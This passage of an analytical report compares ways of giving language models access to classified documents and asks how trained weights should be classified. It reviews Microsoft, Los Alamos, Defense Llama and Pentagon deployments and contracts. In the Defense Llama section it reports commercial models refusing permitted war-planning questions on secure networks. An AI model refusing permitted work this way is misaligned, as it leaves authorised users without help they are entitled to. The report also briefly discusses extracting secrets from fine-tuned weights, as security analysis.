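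To answer a question from several reports, the software can add their adapters together, a method that *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (2026) examines. The laboratory can then withdraw a report by leaving its adapter out of the sum. Keeping a separate adapter for every document becomes impractical as a collection grows, so Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, combine many adapters into one of fixed size. The laboratory can't simply delete one report from a merged adapter, but it could make a new one from the remaining reports. At 0.2 seconds each, reconverting all 10,000 would take about half an hour.

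Merging can also bring out what documents have in common. Mansuri and colleagues averaged the representations of physics papers from one field and asked the resulting model to name the field. A panel of AI judges accepted 73.3% of its answers, but accepted none when the papers were grouped at random. An average of the laboratory's reports might reveal the plant's main problem even if it no longer held the facts of any single report. Merging can also invent details. A model halfway between the pasta recipe and one for Japanese noodles described a dish with heavy cream, which neither recipe used.

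### Four tests

The table lists these methods between quoting a report in the model's input and fine-tuning the model on that report. It covers the case where the software works as intended and any attacker also has the base model.

| Method | Does the base file change? | Does a derived object persist? | Can one document be withdrawn? | Can the source be recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted text | No | Only in caches and logs | Yes | Yes, word for word |
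| Saved key-value cache | No | Yes | Yes, if each document has its own cache | Almost completely |
| Trained cache | No | Yes | Yes, with one cache per document; otherwise by retraining | Many facts, and sometimes nearly all the text |
| Document-made adapter | No | Yes | Yes, until someone merges it with others | Many facts and paraphrases; exact wording is less certain |
| Test-time training | Only the copy in memory | No, if the software resets the weights | Yes, by resetting | Few exact details in the one test described here |
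| Context distillation or fine-tuning into an adapter | No, unless someone merges the adapter | Yes | Only by retraining, unless each document has its own adapter | Some facts and passages |
| Context distillation or fine-tuning of all weights | Yes | Yes | Only by retraining | Some facts and passages |

The methods can't be ranked on a single scale, because a method can do well on one test and badly on another. Test-time training is the only method in the middle of the table that changes the model's weights, yet it may leave nothing behind. Almost all of the classified content can be recovered from a saved key-value cache, even though saving one changes no weights. An official deciding whether an object is classified should care most about whether the content can be recovered. Whether the base file changes matters mainly for deciding if the laboratory can still release that file.

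### Where the definitions give no clear answer

The intelligence community's guidance distinguishes modification from augmentation by whether the weights change. It defines weights as "numerical parameters that collectively determine how prompts are processed" and turned into outputs. Read literally, the guidance treats using a trained cache as augmentation, because the original weights stay frozen. But training sets the numbers in the cache, and they help determine how the model processes every prompt, so they come close to meeting the definition of weights.

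Experiments by Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest that the distinction between modifying a model and augmenting it may have little practical basis. They used the same method to store the same documents both as trained caches and as LoRA adapters. The caches worked better and did less damage to the model's general knowledge. On a standard test, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the adapters grew to about one gigabyte, but only to 54.3% with caches of similar size. An agency that regarded adapters as modification and caches as augmentation could change a system's category by switching file formats, although either file would let the model answer questions about the documents.

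It is also unclear whether an adapter changes the model. The base file stays the same, but the model answers using *W* + *BA*, the base weights plus the adapter's update. If a hypernetwork generated the adapter, nobody trained anything on the agency's data. The weights may still count as altered, because the Intelligence Community guidance gives further training only as an example of how an agency might alter them.

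If loading a trained cache counts as modifying the model, the rules for querying a fine-tuned model could also apply to every prompt entered while the cache is loaded.

Test-time training fits the guidance worst. It would modify the model every time the model read a document, even if the software restored the original weights a minute later. If the layer belonged to the class that Liu and colleagues studied, a lawyer could argue that it was only a form of attention and had not modified the model. The planned six-monthly reviews were a chance to settle such cases, but Feldman knew of no published revision.

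The Department of Energy's "contains or reveals" test for nuclear information works better for most of the middle cases, because it doesn't depend on how someone produced an object. A saved cache of a Secret report meets the test, and so does a trained cache or adapter that lets a model output a classified fact from the report.

The regulation is unclear about objects that retain only a little information from the classified documents, or only a blend of it. A model using a trained cache compressed a hundredfold might correctly answer one in five questions about a report's figures. A merged adapter might reveal the subject of the whole collection but no details of any single report. Weights left over from test-time training might hold information that nobody has managed to extract. The Office of Classification would have to decide such cases.

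A hypernetwork needs the same care if the laboratory trains it on the laboratory's own reports. Its weights would then be fine-tuned on those reports, and every adapter it made, even from a public document, could carry traces of them. If the laboratory trains the hypernetwork only on public text and never writes an adapter or an updated layer back to the base model's file, neither the hypernetwork's file nor the base model's file takes in anything from the reports.

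## What governments and laboratories have deployed

Agencies have had to choose between retrieval and fine-tuning without settled rules for classifying trained weights. Most of what the public knows about their choices comes from press releases, slides, interviews and redacted contracts. These often show which method an agency chose, and sometimes why, but rarely how the weights were marked. They are also not reliable evidence of whether secrets have leaked, because information about a leak inside a classified network would probably be classified.

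### Microsoft's fixed model

Microsoft's 2024 installation of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies is the clearest public case of a supplier keeping a model's weights fixed to protect secrets. William Chappell, a Microsoft executive, told Manson that the model shouldn't learn from users' questions "and then somehow reveal that information".

About 10,000 people could in theory use the system. An analyst's question can be secret even with no document attached, because it shows what the agency is investigating. If the weights never change, a question from one analyst can't reach another through them. Chappell's stated reason therefore mainly concerns keeping secrets from other users and outsiders. Chappell didn't say that Microsoft wanted the weights to stay unclassified or planned to take them out again, though fixed weights would help with both.

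Chappell gave the interview within days of the system's launch, before the intelligence agencies had tested and accredited it. The interview is good evidence of how Microsoft designed the system, but not of how well the design worked.

### Companies that sell retrieval for secret documents

Several companies now sell software that lets agencies use commercial models with secret documents. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes three of them. Unstructured converts files, including unusual classified formats, into text that a retrieval system can search. Arize AI tests and monitors such systems for errors. Ask Sage sells an interface that lets staff ask approved models about their own restricted data.

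Brian Raymond, Unstructured's chief executive and a former CIA analyst, argues that an assistant trained on all of an agency's secrets would destroy compartmentalisation. An analyst who works on Iraq might ask it for the real names of the agency's sources in Asia. In the retrieval systems German describes, that analyst's assistant searches a library that holds only documents on Iraq. Unlike a single store filtered by each user's permissions, separate libraries require two copies of a report that concerns both Iraq and China, and an administrator who withdraws the report has to delete both.

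The executives making this argument profit from it. Raymond expected the Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, to "unlock a lot of demand" for Unstructured's products. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded Ask Sage and left in February 2026, estimated the market at about $2 billion. BigBear.ai, a defence analytics company, had agreed to buy Ask Sage for $250 million, and 14,000 teams in 27 government agencies subscribed to Ask Sage. Those figures are evidence of demand but don't establish that the products are secure, and some of the teams may use Ask Sage only for unclassified work.

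Former CIA analyst Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, called the same difficulty "kind of a Catch-22", because a model that has learned enough to be useful has also learned too much. German warns that the right prompt could extract the contents of any file used in training, but the experiments on fine-tuned models don't support a claim that broad. In the Enron tests, for example, attackers extracted between a third and a half of the phone numbers that appeared only once. Still, a laboratory can't tell in advance which facts attackers could extract.

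Retrieval companies also add software that handles classified information. Monitoring tools, for example, usually need to record the question and the retrieved passages to show why a system gave a wrong answer. An agency that buys such a tool has to protect these records like any other classified log. According to German, secure systems often delete questions and answers at the end of a session, which reduces the risk of exposure.

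### How documents reach the models at Los Alamos

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. It planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with the two other main nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. That May, OpenAI staff arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado had moved to the classified network and was running o3.

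The armed guards are weak evidence that the weights were classified. The weights came from outside the laboratory and had not yet been exposed to any of its classified documents, so the guards were probably protecting OpenAI's commercial property. A laboratory may therefore have to guard a model's weights closely even if they are unclassified.

The laboratory doesn't explain in either statement how o3 gets access to documents or whether anyone has trained it on them. Vox reported that the chatbot had access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear data, which could mean anything from a connected document store to scientists pasting text into a chat window. Vox also described the results of more than 1,000 nuclear tests as "now training data for artificial intelligence". This doesn't establish that the laboratory fine-tuned o3 on the results, because Vox doesn't name OpenAI's model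 in that passage and the laboratory could be training other models on them. Vox uses the term "training data" loosely elsewhere, describing weights as the parameters with which AI systems "process training data".

A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) slide for an industry workshop is just as ambiguous. It lists a "LANL / Nvidia system with classified Open AI models", where LANL is Los Alamos National Laboratory. The phrase could mean that officials had classified the weights, that OpenAI had made special versions for secret work, or only that ordinary models were running on a classified machine. The last reading best fits Los Alamos's own statements. The slide is weak evidence that anyone has marked the weights as classified, and it includes no reason for doing so.

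The evidence is better for Terrier, a separate Los Alamos system. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes it as a chatbot on the classified network that uses retrieval to search more than two million documents. Some come from Rocky Flats, the closed Colorado factory that made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. Terrier's manager calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the laboratory's eight decades of records. Language models now summarise the documents and pick out keywords, and experts can review the results.

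Terrier's main purpose is security and enforcing need to know, according to a March 2026 presentation. Ham (2026) explains in *Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI* that the software links each document to the groups allowed to read it when adding the document to the system. Terrier could therefore check permissions before each search, but Ham doesn't specify when it checks them. The summaries and keywords need the same restrictions as their source documents, because letting everyone read the summaries would undo much of the protection.

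Ham's slides also contain the best clue to how OpenAI's models might get access to documents. Ham wrote "Venado integration coming soon" next to a note that Terrier's staff can easily replace the language model behind the chat. This probably means Terrier would retrieve the passages and a model on Venado would answer from them. If so, the two systems were still separate in March 2026, about six months after the laboratory announced that o3 was running on the classified network.

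Retrieval makes the language model easy to replace. Terrier stores its documents, summaries and permission groups outside the model, so the laboratory can install a newer model without training it on two million documents. Ham lists this as a convenience, and neither Ham nor Bartman gives the classification of the weights as a reason for choosing retrieval.

### Joint training by the nuclear laboratories

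Los Alamos is also helping to develop a way to train models on data that several laboratories hold. Sandia Lab News reports that Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia spent about a year building a prototype that uses federated learning, which trains one model on data stored in different places. Sandia led the work, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the three laboratories, paid for it.

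insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025) describes the process. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data. Software then collects the updated weights, averages them and sends the result back for the next round, while the data stays where it is. In the simplest version, with equal shares, each weight becomes

new weight = (Los Alamos's weight + Livermore's weight + Sandia's weight) / 3.

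Suppose one weight starts at 0.500, and training moves it to 0.503 at Los Alamos, 0.497 at Livermore and 0.506 at Sandia. The average is 0.502. Los Alamos knows its own number, so it can work out that the other two add up to

3 × 0.502 − 0.503 = 1.003,

but it can't tell from this which number came from which laboratory. If only two laboratories took part, each could calculate the other's weights exactly. The computer that does the averaging receives all three sets separately unless the software hides them from it.

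Federated learning keeps the documents where they are stored, but it still sends out numbers shaped by training on them. If the documents are secret, each transfer needs the same scrutiny as any other fine-tuned weights. Because all three collections have influenced the combined model, a strict rule would limit it to people with permission for all three. If Los Alamos withdrew a report, reliably removing its influence would mean retraining the model that Livermore and Sandia also use.

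Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2026) show that the project has worked with Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Continued pretraining, which trains a finished model to predict the next token in more text, was working. The laboratories were still evaluating supervised fine-tuning, which uses example questions and answers. All the federated learning software they tried had trouble at first handling models this large. Sending three 140-gigabyte copies of the larger model to a central computer and three back would move 840 gigabytes each round.

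Because Llama's base weights are public, anyone who obtained the trained model could compare it with the original, which makes several of the attacks on fine-tuned models stronger.

Si Hammond, who directs NNSA's advanced computing programme, told Sandia Lab News that the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models "with our classified datasets" so that they would be accurate and relevant to its work. Officials rarely argue so directly for training on nuclear secrets. But the statement describes a future need and doesn't establish that the prototype had trained on classified data.

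A panel covered by OrangeSlices AI's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* asked who would own a model trained on several laboratories' classified data, but had no answer. The panel also noted that the national laboratories lack a common vocabulary for deciding which classification levels apply to which kinds of information. Without one, Livermore and Los Alamos might review the same averaged weights and disagree about how to mark them.

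### Defense Llama

Defense Llama, a fine-tuned model that Scale AI released in November 2024, runs on classified networks, but nothing in the public accounts indicates that its training data was classified. The data included military doctrine, humanitarian law, and policies that reflect the Defense Department's rules on armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI, according to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024).

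Most texts of these kinds are public, although some military doctrine is restricted. Scale AI doesn't say whether every document was unclassified. If all of them were, the fine-tuned weights could have been unclassified when they entered the secret network, unless someone decided to classify the compilation. The weights would then be in much the same position as an ordinary base model that starts reading classified documents on that network.

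Scale AI also fine-tuned its model mainly to change how it responded, rather than to teach it secrets. Dan Tadross, who ran the company's federal business, told DefenseScoop that commercial models kept refusing questions about war planning, even on secure networks (*Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, 2024). An officer planning an exercise might get advice to seek a diplomatic solution. Tadross also wanted to replace the models' informal tone, which users didn't trust. The company trained the model on examples based on the intelligence community's style guides and on feedback about its answers.

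In DefenseScoop's demonstration, Defense Llama answered questions about choosing munitions and about Iran's tactics, while an unnamed commercial model refused. Neither task obviously needs classified training data. A laboratory facing similar refusals could fine-tune a model on public text to change how it responds, then use retrieval to give it classified facts. The weights would contain nothing from the classified store unless the laboratory later trained the model on conversations about that material. Tadross declined to name the networks or units using Defense Llama, so the public cannot check what its users have since added.

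### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported a Pentagon plan that would go much further. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train military versions of their models in data centres accredited for classified work. The government would still own the data, and company staff could see it only in rare cases and with suitable clearances. Before using classified data, the Pentagon would test how well the models performed after training on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

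Because the plan uses copies, the company's original weights would have no contact with the classified data, and only the military copy would need a decision about how to classify trained weights. This may be why the Pentagon chose copies, but the published summaries don't give that reason. The Pentagon could also use the trials on unclassified data to measure memorisation safely, by planting made-up secrets in the image captions and seeing how many it could extract from the trained model, but the official described the trials only as tests of performance.

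Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that the training could expose secrets inside the department, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. He was less worried about the information becoming public, since the models would be for military use only. But if the whole department used the same model, it could give staff information they weren't cleared to see.

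Mehta's warning is consistent with the technical evidence, because software can't filter one set of weights for each reader the way it can filter a document store. The reassurance about the public is weaker, since it depends on nobody stealing the weights or releasing them by mistake.

*Building a Specialized GPT*, an article published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes training on classified data as if it were already happening. In it, Army programme manager Brandon Stackpole sets out three stages. The model trains on unclassified military text, then on classified documents in an isolated system, and finally on corrections from cleared analysts. Stackpole adds retrieval so that the model has to find and cite documents instead of answering from memory. The training would still leave information in the weights, and someone with a copy of them could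 look for it without using the retrieval software.

Stackpole doesn't name a system, and the account conflicts with The Decoder's report that models on classified networks could previously read secret data but not learn from it. Stackpole may have been describing how such a model should work, or an undisclosed project. The article is too vague to count as evidence of a deployment.

No public confirmation appears to have emerged by early December 2026 that the Pentagon had begun the training reported in March. The Pentagon did expand its use of commercial models on classified networks, though access to a classified network doesn't imply training on the data there. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reports that the department announced agreements on 1 May with companies including Nvidia, Google and SpaceX.

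The department was also replacing Anthropic's models after a dispute over whether the company could restrict their military use. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading supplier could change every month.

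Michael didn't discuss fine-tuning, but the migration illustrates a disadvantage of it. An agency that uses retrieval can usually keep its documents, permissions and index when it changes the language model. If the Pentagon had trained Anthropic's models on years of classified reports, it would have had to repeat the training with each new supplier's model. It would also have held weights that combined Anthropic's property with government secrets and couldn't simply be returned to the company.

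Vincent also describes the models on GenAI.mil as "government-tuned", but this is no evidence that the Pentagon's plan has gone ahead. German reported in April that the platform handled only unclassified work, and "tuned" can refer to a model's tone or refusals as easily as its knowledge.

### What the published contracts reveal

Contracts could settle some of these questions if they specified who may train a model, on what data, and who keeps the resulting weights. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces parts of the company's agreement for classified networks and describes others. The department can use the models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs the safety software, and OpenAI engineers with clearances help the government use the system. The company doesn't mention training on classified data, who owns the trained weights, or how to mark them.

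Running models only in the cloud also keeps the weights off drones and other equipment that an enemy might capture. This benefit for secrecy is an inference, since OpenAI's stated reason for the restriction is to prevent the military from using its models in autonomous weapons.

OpenAI's safety arrangements could also allow classified text to affect model weights. The company says it will update the automated filters that check for forbidden uses, and that its researchers will help improve its systems over time. If they trained a filter on classified conversations, the filter's weights might need protection even though the main model hadn't changed. They could avoid this by training on made-up examples, but the published terms don't specify what data they may use.

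The Intercept, a news organisation, sued the Pentagon for its AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reports that the pages cover July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments. All four agreements contain an information-sharing provision that lets data pass both ways between the company and the Pentagon. That data might include material to train on, but it could also be test results or fault reports, so the provision doesn't by itself establish that a company may train on classified data or take the trained weights away.

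Amendment P00003, one of the released documents, asks OpenAI for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". A company can reduce refusals by training on doctrine and law, as Defense Llama shows, so the request doesn't imply training on classified data. OpenAI denies ever agreeing to it. In Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a company spokesperson describes the document as an early draft and says the department removed the wording before the two sides signed.

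The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received has a draft marking. A government lawyer confirmed that P00003 was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A term in the released pages may therefore not be in force. The government also blacked out large parts of the documents, and those parts could include a rule about training or custody.
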